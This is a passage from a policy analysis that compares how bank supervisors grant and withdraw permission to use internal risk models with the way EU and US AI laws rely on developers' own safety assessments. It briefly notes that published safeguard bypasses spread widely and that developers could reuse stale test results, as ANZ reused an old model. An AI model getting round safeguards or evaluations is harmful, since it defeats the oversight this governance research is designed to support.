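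The UK let the multiplier rise but allowed banks to offset the resulting increase in required capital. Under the PRA's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020), announced on 30 March, a bank could reduce the capital it held for risks missing from its model. In the PRA's example, a bank with four exceptions has a model-based requirement of 1,000 and holds another 400 for the missing risks. With ten exceptions, the model-based requirement rises to 1,333, so the bank cuts its capital for missing risks to 67 and the total stays at 1,400. Banks could not cut this capital below zero, so a bank that held little of it could get less relief.

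The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, can use its judgement to add to a bank's multiplier to compensate for risks the bank may have underestimated. On 16 April, the ECB (2020) temporarily lowered this supervisory part of the multiplier to offset the increase from exceptions. It wanted to avoid amplifying the crisis and to help banks continue buying and selling securities for their customers.

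In June, the EU's *Article 500c Exclusion of overshootings from the calculation of the back-testing addend* (2020) gave supervisors a narrower power to exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 in individual cases, provided that a deficient model had not caused them. The UK still applied EU banking law at the time. In its *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020), the PRA ended the general relief on 30 September and told banks to apply for exclusions under the new article.

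### Was the relief sound statistics or forbearance?

Forbearance is a supervisor's decision not to enforce a rule, usually to spare banks or markets. The law firm Shearman used the word in *UK Prudential Regulator Publishes Capital Requirements* (2020), its summary of the British measure.

There was a good statistical argument for relief. The calculation behind the red zone assumes that exceptions are independent, and in March 2020 they clearly weren't. Suppose an accurate model still averages 2.5 exceptions a year, but they always arrive in runs of five, with each run starting at random. The chance of ten or more exceptions in a year rises from about 0.025% to 9%, so a red result would be quite weak evidence of a bad model.

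Abboud and colleagues also tested whether better models would have avoided the exceptions. They ran several standard models on a simple portfolio of US shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best model, which updated daily and was designed to react quickly to volatility, had six exceptions, almost the same as the large banks' average on much more complicated portfolios. They concluded that market conditions were the main cause. In *Market Risk Measurement*, a chapter on lessons from the crisis, Lazar and Zhang argue that so many exceptions would normally push capital requirements too high.

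The comparison doesn't fully clear the banks' models, because the good standard model they roughly matched may also have been inadequate. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that banks have often reported value-at-risk figures that are too high, which should have reduced their exceptions. Some of the problem may also have been fixable. The test model with week-old data and settings from 2019 had 11 exceptions, and other research cited in the note shows that trading desks' models were slow to take in new information. Under the 1996 reasoning, a slow data feed is a good reason to penalise a bank. The note also came from one of the regulators that had granted the relief.

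The first round of relief was forbearance, even if the exceptions were weak evidence against most models. Regulators acted before they knew the causes, and the US exclusion depended on an exception's date, not its cause. The ECB's aim of supporting market liquidity was unrelated to the models' accuracy. The relief may well have been right in a crisis, but it meant that a bank with a poor model could benefit too. The later rules in the EU and UK were closer to the Committee's original reasoning, because supervisors considered each bank's case and did not excuse exceptions that a deficient model had caused.

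The chair of the ECB's supervisory arm asked legislators to trust supervisors with some of this freedom beyond the temporary measures, according to Wilkes (2020), in *FRTB Special report 2020*. The EU has since written conditions for future relief into law. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/789* (2025), the EBA must find that severe cross-border stress or a major regime shift has occurred, and that it has probably made the test results a poor guide to whether models are adequate. The EBA must compare volatility with the levels in 2008 and 2020, and examine how fast markets changed and whether correlations shifted. A jump in volatility alone may not be enough. These conditions leave a lot to judgement, but banks know them before the next crisis.

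### What a graduated scale needs

The banking scale works as well as it does because trading produces a result every day. With only 12 results a year, an accurate model would have no exceptions in 89% of years, but a model with 97% coverage would also have none in 69%, so a clean record would be weak evidence that a model was accurate. A regulator that wanted a similar scale for AI developers would need forecasts it could check hundreds of times.

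It would also need failures that people can count without much argument. Banking exceptions are easy to count because the bank writes its forecast down beforehand. A developer could forecast, for example, that a safeguard will block 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and an outside team could check a sample. There is no comparable daily result against which to check Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 can't stand in for rare weapons experts.

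The failures should also be roughly independent, which may be hard to achieve for AI. If someone finds a way around a safeguard and posts it online, thousands of others may use it within a day. A regulator that counted each use would count one fault thousands of times. It could instead count distinct faults and consider the amount of harm separately, but it would then have to decide which failures share a cause, and the developer would hold most of the information needed to do that.

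## What happened when supervisors restricted or withdrew banks' permissions?

New Zealand's central bank acted against two large banks for calculating their capital with models it had never approved, rather than for the bad forecasts that backtesting catches. Westpac kept its permission after two years of fixing the problems. ANZ lost its permission for one type of risk.

Both are among the four banks in New Zealand that may use internal models. The models at issue covered credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay, and operational risk, the risk of losses from things like failed computer systems, staff mistakes and lawsuits. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand approves the models, but according to Deloitte's *Section 95* (2019), an independent review of ANZ, it historically relied on banks' directors rather than on-site inspections to check that banks were using them. Twice a year, directors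 must sign a statement that, after due enquiry, they believe the bank has complied with the conditions of its registration. A false statement can bring a prison sentence of up to three years, according to Vaughan's *RBNZ revokes ANZ NZ's accreditation to model its own capital requirements*.

### Westpac: an add-on and a deadline

Westpac's New Zealand unit began disclosing in September 2016 that it had broken some of the rules on credit models, according to a company statement published by interest.co.nz. The central bank then made it commission an independent review. Of the 35 models Westpac was using, 17 were unapproved, as were 21 of another 32 it had used at some point since gaining permission in 2008, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Westpac capital requirements increased after breaching regulatory obligations* (2017). Westpac had also failed to set up the controls that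 its permission required.

The Reserve Bank let Westpac keep its permission but raised its minimum total capital from 8% to 10% of risk-weighted assets, with the usual 2.5% buffer on top. It gave the bank 18 months to fix the problems or risk losing the permission. Westpac also promised to keep its total capital above 15.1% until it had fixed them.

Westpac's capital ratio was 16.1%, so it didn't have to raise any money. But its margin shrank from 5.6 percentage points above its requirement, including the buffer, to one point above the level it had promised to keep. Westpac did not dispute the findings and said it was disappointed not to have met the requirements. It added that its capital had stayed well above the required levels. The Reserve Bank agreed, and accepted that Westpac had not deliberately tried to reduce its capital.

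In November 2019, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand let Westpac keep its permission. The bank had changed its processes, governance and staffing, and had submitted a set of new credit models for approval. In some areas its risk models and processes were now ahead of its peers', according to the Reserve Bank's *Westpac successfully completes remediation process*. The add-on ended on 31 December, but Westpac still had to meet several requirements to keep the permission. The decision came about six months after the original 18-month deadline. The deadline may have been flexible, or the Reserve Bank may have needed the extra time to check the work.

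### ANZ: one permission revoked

In December 2014, ANZ's New Zealand unit stopped running its approved model for operational risk without asking the Reserve Bank. From then on, it scaled up the model's last result each year as the business grew, according to ANZ's *Operational Risk Capital non-compliance*. The bank believed the Reserve Bank had approved this method. It found the mistake in April 2019, during a review the Reserve Bank had encouraged it to carry out, and reported it. By ANZ's dates, the bank had gone more than four years without an approved model, while Deloitte put it at more than five.

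In May 2019, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand revoked ANZ's permission to model operational risk and moved it to the standardised approach for that risk. ANZ's minimum capital for operational risk rose by about 60%, to NZ$760 million, according to the Reserve Bank's *Reserve Bank censures ANZ*. Howard's *RBNZ demands assurance ANZ NZ is operating prudently* reports that ANZ could still use 44 other internal models. Like Westpac, ANZ didn't need new capital, because the requirement rose by NZ$277 million and the bank held almost NZ$3.5 billion more than it had to.

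ANZ accepted the decision. It described the error as isolated and said it believed its controls were appropriate. The Reserve Bank wasn't satisfied, and in June it ordered two independent reviews, which Deloitte carried out.

In the first review, Deloitte contradicted what ANZ had said about its controls. It found that staff had trusted verbal assurances and failed to question the status quo, and that it was unclear who in the risk teams was responsible for what. Annual audits and a 2018 audit of compliance with the capital rules had missed the error. Deloitte also thought the Westpac case could have prompted ANZ to check its own models thoroughly. It found no sign that anyone had meant to deceive. ANZ's chair welcomed the findings and conceded that the bank should never have needed such a review, according to ANZ's *RBNZ section 95 review* (2019).

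The central bank then required an outside party to confirm by June 2021 that ANZ had carried out all of Deloitte's recommendations (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, *Reserve Bank requires improvements to ANZ New Zealand’s director attestation processes*, 2019). The follow-up found that the complacency had gone and that ANZ had made the main changes, although parts of the new system were not yet fully established (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2022).

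### Why the outcomes differed

Westpac kept its permission even though it had been using unapproved models for longer than ANZ, and for a much more important part of its business. The Reserve Bank's announcements don't compare the two cases, so we have to infer its reasons.

ANZ's conduct may have counted against it. Its directors had repeatedly signed statements that the bank was complying when it wasn't, and the Reserve Bank stressed this when it revoked the permission. Westpac, by contrast, had been disclosing its breaches for a year before the Reserve Bank acted. ANZ had also had more than a year to learn from Westpac's example.

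But conduct can't be the whole explanation, because the Reserve Bank treated a similar failure at ANZ differently. In November 2019, the second review found that ANZ was using credit models without approval. Deloitte thought the causes were probably similar to those of the operational-risk breach, although these lapses were about ten years old. This time, the Reserve Bank announced no further withdrawal. In *ANZ capital requirements s95 report completed* (2020), the Reserve Bank of New Zealand said it would work with ANZ to make sure the problems were fixed, and was confident that ANZ would fix them.

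A better explanation is that the operational-risk permission was easy to withdraw. ANZ had no approved model left to repair, and the central bank was already proposing to move every bank to a standardised approach for operational risk, so there was little point in asking ANZ to build a new one. Even after the increase, operational risk accounted for less than a tenth of the capital ANZ had to hold. By contrast, if Westpac had lost its permission, the standardised approach would have applied to its whole loan book.

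Withdrawal also wasn't clearly the heavier penalty. ANZ's move to the standardised approach lowered its total capital ratio by 0.6 percentage points. Westpac kept its permission, but the add-on raised its minimum by two percentage points. The add-on therefore reduced Westpac's room above the minimum by more than withdrawal reduced ANZ's, although it lasted only two years.

A third bank, BNZ, also received an add-on in 2019. It had miscalculated the risk-weighted assets for several kinds of business loan, which made its capital position look stronger than it was. The Reserve Bank raised the capital BNZ had to hold for operational risk from NZ$350 million to NZ$600 million, according to Banking Day's *Compliance fiasco might hasten BNZ sell-down*. The increase was about 70%, proportionally slightly more than ANZ's.

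### The ECB's review of internal models

The ECB has examined far more models than New Zealand's central bank. It began a targeted review in 2016 because regulators were concerned that banks' models were producing different capital requirements for reasons unrelated to risk. By the time it published the results in *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), its teams had carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The investigations covered nearly all the approved models for trading risk and for the risk that the other party to a derivative fails to pay. There were too many credit models to inspect, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending or appeared to perform worst. Experts, generally from a different national supervisor or the ECB itself, checked each team's report for consistency.

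The teams recorded more than 5,800 findings and rated about 30% of them high or very high in severity. The total somewhat overstates how badly the banks had behaved, since some findings arose because national supervisors had previously read the rules differently or the rules had been unclear.

Many of the faults were in the calculations. The ECB gives the example of a bank whose borrowers increase from 500 to 2,400 over seven years, while the share that default each year falls from 5% to 2.3%. The rules require the bank to average the seven yearly rates, which gives 3.1%. In several investigations, banks had instead divided all their defaults by all their borrowers. In the example, this gives 2.7%, because the later years have more borrowers and lower default rates. That estimate is more than a tenth too low, yet it would have looked cautious in a backtest on the final year, when only 2.3%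 of borrowers defaulted. An inspector can find this kind of error by reading the method, long before there is a bad year.

The ECB mostly responded with two measures:

- An **obligation** orders the bank to correct or justify something by a deadline. More than 40% of the deadlines were between 12 and 18 months away.
- A **limitation** restricts or adjusts the model straight away, usually until the bank has met the related obligations. For example, the ECB can bar the bank from using the model for certain loans, or multiply the model's estimates.

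If a bank ignores either one, the ECB may revoke its permission. Of the 253 decisions that followed the investigations, 186 included at least one limitation, for a total of 319. Many were modest. When the ECB multiplied a bank's estimates of how likely borrowers were to default, the multiplier was between 1.1 and 1.2 in almost 65% of cases.

A multiplier only works if the supervisor has some idea of how wrong the model is. Large companies and banks rarely default, so their lenders have few past defaults from which to estimate their losses. The ECB often couldn't measure the error in these estimates, so it set a minimum instead, typically the fixed values that regulators prescribe for banks using a simpler kind of credit model. In a few cases it doubted so much of the model that it set the minimum at the standardised requirement.

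At that point, the permission no longer saves the bank any capital, but the bank still has to pay to run and repair the model. The ECB nevertheless considered this milder than revocation, because the bank could choose whether to fix the model or apply to return to a simpler approach.

For trading models, the ECB used its power to add to a bank's multiplier, based on the number and severity of the faults the bank had not yet fixed. Across 30 banks, the average addition to the value-at-risk multiplier was 0.63 on a starting value of 3, or 21%. The addition rose in half the cases and fell or stayed the same in the rest, so the review also corrected some penalties that had been too harsh by the new common standard.

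The ECB estimated that its decisions would raise the total risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models by 12%, from €2,248 billion to €2,523 billion. Credit models accounted for more than 90% of the increase. The estimate includes the effect of model changes that the ECB approved at the same time as it imposed the limitations, and it excludes the effect of any later fixes by the banks. The median increase per investigation was 10% but the average was 26%, because some investigations led to much larger increases than most.

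The ECB still concluded that banks could keep using internal models. Most of the pressure on banks came from restrictions that would end once a bank had fixed its model.

### Banks that gave up their models

Before the inspectors arrived or the ECB sent a decision, some banks improved their models, dropped requests to change them, or asked to stop using some models and return to a simpler approach. A bank's permission can therefore become narrower without the supervisor revoking anything.

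It is hard to tell whether this is a good result. A bank that abandons a weak model because it expects an inspection has done what the supervisor would want. But a bank may also abandon a sound model because the inspections and paperwork cost more than the model saves in capital. The more recent decisions by Bank of Montreal and UBS to use the standardised approach for trading look more like the second case.

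### Why supervisors prefer add-ons

Supervisors' preference for fixing models over withdrawing permission predates all of these cases. DNB (2009), the Dutch central bank, said it would not always withdraw permission when a bank stopped meeting the requirements for credit models. DNB and the bank would generally first consider whether the model could be adjusted. If the model underestimated risk and the bank couldn't fix it at once, the bank had to make its estimates more conservative in the meantime. DNB admitted that, strictly speaking, such a bank no longer had a validated model.

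An add-on protects against the error immediately and leaves the bank with a reason to repair the model. Withdrawal discards whatever the model did well, and the standardised approach may measure some risks less accurately. The drawback of add-ons is that a bank can break the terms of its permission for years and expect to keep it. Westpac broke its terms for most of a decade, and it could absorb the penalty without raising capital.

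New Zealand's central bank responded to four failures at three banks and withdrew a permission once. All four were failures of governance or basic calculation, and none came to light because a model's forecasts were wrong. The ECB found that weak validation and governance were the most common faults in derivatives models, but that credit models mostly had problems with data and method. The only outright withdrawal in these cases followed a governance failure, while doubts about the estimates themselves led to add-ons and minimums. One withdrawal is far too few to establish a rule, and all these decisions date from 2021 or earlier, so supervisors may have become stricter or more lenient since.

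The ANZ case gives some support to the idea that small permissions are easier to revoke. The Reserve Bank could withdraw ANZ's permission to model operational risk without affecting its other 44 models. By contrast, it threatened to revoke Westpac's whole permission but never did. Still, withdrawing ANZ's permission would have been easy whatever its size, because operational-risk models were already due to end.

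An AI developer could go wrong in the same way as ANZ. If it had permission to rely on a particular set of tests, it could stop running them and apply an old result to its new models. Reusing results is sometimes reasonable. Anthropic based its finding that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2 partly on earlier tests of Mythos 5.1, and it explained why. But a regulator that relied on such findings would need to agree with the developer in advance when an old result can replace a new test. It would also have to check which tests the developer was running, since ANZ's directors signed off on a model that the bank had stopped using years before.

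## How far do current AI laws rely on developers' own assessments?

Current AI laws rely heavily on developers' own assessments, usually without requiring a regulator to approve them first. In the EU, California and New York, a developer tests its own model, judges the risk and takes the precautions its own policy sets out for that result. An EU code of practice contains the nearest equivalent to a trading desk's permission, a rule that gives a model lighter treatment if its developer judges it to be about as safe as an earlier one.

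### The EU: the developer judges first

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

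The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. The Commission's page on it, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that doesn't follow the Code must still assess its own model and show the Commission that it complies with the law in some other adequate way.

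A signatory must assess at least four risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines tiers of capability, decides what level of risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then assess it again.

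The developer's obligations therefore depend on its own findings, measured against criteria it wrote. The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, but the developer chooses them. If the developer looks for qualified evaluators early and can't find any, it can proceed without them, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty.

The developer reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and include at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that others can interpret the results for themselves. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. These conditions are a little like triggers, but the developer writes them and the consequence is another self-assessment.

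The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it doesn't have to approve it. As a small concession, it can let a developer send the full report up to 15 business days late if it considers that the developer is acting in good faith.

### When the Commission disagrees

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect a few days earlier, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but not the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

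The Commission can first demand documents from the developer. If these are insufficient, Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts. The Office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can request access to the model and its source code, and its findings can contradict the developer's.

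Article 93 sets out what the Commission can do next. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can request mitigation measures. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Alternatively, the developer can offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

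The Commission can therefore override a developer's judgement without banning the model or fining anyone, but this doesn't revoke the developer's permission to rely on its own assessments. If the AI Office found that a developer's biological tests were poor, it could demand better safeguards on the model in question. However, these articles don't let it stop relying on the developer's biological assessments and apply its own list of duties instead. The developer would assess its next model in the same way unless the Commission intervened again.

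The Commission has started to use the first of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

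The AI Office may struggle to check developers' answers. Christoph describes the unit responsible for these models as small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three European organisations argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as evaluation results. The AI Office would need many specialist staff to inspect developers as closely as the European Central Bank inspected banks' models.

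The Commission's guidelines also promise more trust to developers that sign the Code, while others can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. Christoph sees this as an incentive for Meta, the most prominent developer that hasn't signed. The extra trust is a mild form of reliance on a developer as a whole. It is fairly crude, because developers earn it by signing the Code rather than by showing that their past assessments were accurate.

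### Arguing a model out of the rules

A developer can also try to avoid the systemic-risk rules. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the condition for systemic risk. It can argue at the same time that the model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Commission rejects the argument if the evidence is too weak. If it accepts the argument, the Article 55 duties don't apply.

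This fits the definition of a permission well, and the developer has to prove its case. The Commission also seems able to reverse its decision, since it can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative. After such a designation, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and give new reasons when it does.

The exemption in Article 52 covers every risk at once, so a developer can't get relief for biological weapons risk alone. It is also meant for exceptional cases, so the most capable models are unlikely to get it.

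It could become more important as training gets cheaper. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed its rules would apply to only about 5–15 developers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the computing threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold and create a quick, reliable way for developers to contest the presumption.

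For AI systems with sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the Act instead lets a company classify its own system as not high-risk. The classification stands unless a national authority has good reason to doubt it and challenges it under Article 80. The duties for these systems don't apply until December 2027, so this arrangement is still untested.

### Models similar to a safe one

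The Code's lighter treatment for similar models is more granular than Article 52. A developer compares a new model with a "safe reference model" one risk at a time, so it could claim the lighter treatment for biological weapons but not for loss of control.

The reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and its report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. Second, the developer must know enough about the model, which the Code assumes is true of the developer's own models. Third, there must be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

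The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause that kind of harm
- it scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on light-weight tests of both general ability and the dangerous ability in question
- the developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards, and has no other reason to believe, that would make the risk materially greater

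The developer can ignore a minor increase in ability if it doesn't materially increase the risk. It also has to leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty.

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a large model and then makes a smaller version. The smaller version scores lower on every test of general, biological and cyber ability, so the developer claims the lighter treatment for biological and cyber risks. It doesn't claim it for loss of control, because the smaller version was trained with a new method that might make it more likely to ignore instructions. Outside evaluators then have to test the smaller version for loss of control but not for the other two risks.

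A new flagship model would rarely qualify, because it would normally score higher on general ability even if it were no more dangerous. The rule is therefore most useful for smaller models and minor updates. METR's (2025) template for a developer's safety framework includes a section on similar models.

#### What the developer no longer has to do

A model with this status is exempt from several duties:

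- **Outside testing before release.** The developer doesn't need independent evaluators for that risk.
- **Free access after release.** It doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to study that risk, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Regular updates.** Developers normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A model that qualifies for every risk identified is exempt.
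- **Publication.** The developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the model's report.

The developer still has to assess the model itself and justify the claim of similarity in its report to the AI Office. It is excused mainly from letting outsiders test the model and from publishing its findings. This is almost the opposite of the banking approach, in which a trading desk with permission to use the bank's model faces extra tests because it has that permission.

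The exemption is defensible because qualified evaluators are scarce, and testing a weaker copy of a model they have already studied would waste their time. But if the reference model was on the market before July 2025, or the developer couldn't find an evaluator, it may not have had outside testing either, and both models could go without it.

Small increases might also accumulate, because the Code doesn't explicitly prevent a developer from using a similar model as the reference for the next one. If ten models in a row each scored 2% higher than the last, the final one would score about 22% higher than the original. The Code seems to treat the exempted work as an unfinished part of the full assessment, which suggests that a similar model shouldn't serve as a reference, but it would be better if the Code said so directly.

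#### How a model loses the treatment

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable one. If it can't, it must treat the newer model as subject to the whole Code and complete all the work it skipped.

This fallback has a deadline, and the model can stay on the market in the meantime, but the trigger is vague. A reference model presumably loses its status when there is good reason to think its risks are unacceptable, yet the Code doesn't specify who decides this or how. In practice the developer will often decide, because it has the most information.

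A developer could also release several generations of models before the six-month deadline. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1. Other rules offer some protection during this period. For example, a serious incident involving the reference model can oblige the developer to update the newer model's report. If the developer no longer considers the risks acceptable, it must act on the newer model too.

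The AI Office doesn't grant the lighter treatment, so it has nothing to revoke. It can question the developer's justification, evaluate the model, and enforce the Act if the claim is wrong. The arrangement has most of the parts of a granular permission, including a unit (one risk in one model), conditions and a fallback, but not the regulator's agreement.

The Code contains one other exemption based on comparison. A developer doesn't have to follow the Code's security rules for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

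### California: following your own framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set danger thresholds, test their models and apply safeguards based on the results. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators took part.

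A developer's findings therefore affect its legal duties, because they determine what its own framework requires. For example, if a developer has committed in its framework to stronger security for any model above a certain biological threshold, it doesn't owe that security for a model it finds to be below the threshold. No official has to agree with the finding or the threshold.

The developer can also change the framework without approval, unlike a bank changing its internal model, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

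Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a developer is unlikely to violate it just because such an assessment turns out to be too optimistic. SB 53 may also encourage vague frameworks, since a developer that commits to less is less likely to break its framework.

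If the attorney general wins such a case, the developer pays a penalty and continues to assess its own models. SB 53 has no procedure for the state to stop relying on a developer's assessment of one risk, because the state never agreed to rely on it.

### Checking the checkers

Two more Californian laws, signed in September 2026, concern those who check AI developers. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI models and systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. SB 813 became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

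A California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 described verification organisations as auditors that a state agency designates for their demonstrated expertise. These auditors would check a model against state law or an "advanced safety standard".

AB 1405 includes the clearest power of revocation in any of these American laws. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, the agency can investigate suspected violations, remove an auditor from the registry for a violation, and refer the case to the attorney general. Removing an auditor does not affect the developer's own right to assess its models.

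The power to remove an auditor's registration could still be useful to a regulator that relied on developers' assessments. Outside validation is only worth having if the validator has something to lose by being careless, and an auditor whose business depends on its registration has a lot to lose. But removing an auditor wouldn't show the regulator which of a developer's findings were wrong.

### New York, Illinois and the White House

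New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience checking companies' own risk estimates. But the Act starts from the developer's framework and doesn't create a system of permissions.

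Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. This is an improvement on the developer's word alone, because an auditor can contradict the developer. But a bad audit result would work like a failed backtest only if the law set out in advance how it would change the developer's duties.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company's assessment has no legal effect under the accord, so there is no legal reliance to withdraw.

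### What the laws have in common

| Regime | Who makes the assessment? | Who may contradict it? | Do obligations depend on the result? | Can reliance be withdrawn short of a ban or fine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 52 | Developer | Commission | Yes, for all systemic-risk duties | Yes, by designating the model |
| EU: Article 55 and the Code | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | AI Office and its experts | Yes, under the developer's own criteria | Partly, through mitigation measures or binding commitments |
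| EU: similar models under the Code | Developer | AI Office and its experts | Yes, risk by risk | Partly, since the full Code applies if no reference model remains |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Attorney general, in court | Yes, through the developer's own framework | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Independent auditors | State agency can investigate auditors | Audits check compliance with existing law or a safety standard | An auditor can lose its registration |
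| New York RAISE Act | Developer | State authorities | Yes, through the developer's own framework | No system of permissions |
| White House accord | Company | External auditor | Not legally | No legal reliance to withdraw |

Except under Article 52, a developer's assessment can take effect without a regulator's agreement. A regulator or court may disagree later, but by then the model may have been on the market for months. Bank supervisors, by contrast, require a trading desk to supply a year of test results before it can use its risk model.

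These laws also lack a counterpart to the standardised approach. If the Commission stopped trusting a developer's cyberattack assessments, it would have no predefined cyberattack duties to apply instead. Even a model that loses the Code's lighter treatment returns to rules under which the developer still assesses the model's risk.

The EU could move closer to the banking rules by requiring the AI Office to approve each claim that models are similar, and letting it withdraw that approval for a single risk. This would combine the regulator's agreement required under Article 52, which covers all risks together, with the risk-by-risk treatment of similar models, which currently needs nobody's agreement. This is a suggestion based on the banking rules, and neither the Act nor the Code provides for it. It would also add work for an office that already seems short of staff.

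## Should permission attach to the developer, the model, the risk domain or the method?

If the AI Office had to approve claims one risk at a time, permission would attach to the risk domain. A regulator could instead attach it to a whole developer, a single model or an assessment method. The Basel rules set out what makes a trading desk a workable unit of permission, and a regulator could judge these four options by the same criteria, although the rules can't determine which is best for AI.

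### What makes a trading desk workable

Under the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, a trading desk is an unambiguously defined group of traders or trading accounts, and each account belongs to only one desk. The bank proposes its own desks, but the supervisor must approve the definitions and can decide they are too broad. The bank can't assign a trader to several desks just to improve its chances of passing the tests.

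A desk must also produce its own risk reports at least once a week, including its profits, losses and backtesting results, so a supervisor can see whether the model works for that desk without studying the rest of the bank. One or two head traders oversee the desk and can answer for a failure.

Finally, the supervisor can isolate a failure. If one desk loses permission, the others can keep using the model, although the isolation isn't perfect because moving one desk can remove offsets with others. A bank that uses models must also calculate the standardised charge for each eligible desk as if it stood alone, which gives the bank and the supervisor an idea of how much more capital would be required if the desk lost permission.

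Of these criteria, the Committee apparently considers measured results more essential than having a head of desk. A bank can apply to model certain currency and commodity positions on a "notional" desk that has no traders and only has to meet the quantitative requirements.

### The developer

A company is the easiest unit to identify. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers, such as those spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and rely less on the features of particular models.

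They argue partly that models change too quickly for legal definitions to keep up. Laws often identify powerful models by the computing power used to train them. But in 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill of that year. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power to answer each question or by connecting it to other software. The companies at the frontier, and the amounts they spend, change more slowly.

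Some risks don't come from any single model. A rival might steal a developer's research secrets, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a developer with two models. One is a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if each might look acceptable alone.

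They compare AI with finance, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, so regulating drugs one product at a time makes more sense. A company could try to evade the rules by splitting its spending between subsidiaries, but they argue that the law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers.

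*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) also recommends looking at the whole company. An auditor who looks only at a developer's main product might correctly find it well controlled but miss an internal tool with much broader permissions. This support isn't entirely independent, since Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many listed authors.

A developer has fairly clear boundaries and someone in charge, but if permission attaches to the developer, a regulator can't limit its response to the area that failed. If it found serious faults in the developer's cyberattack tests, it could act only by withdrawing the whole permission. New Zealand's central bank threatened to do this to Westpac but never did.

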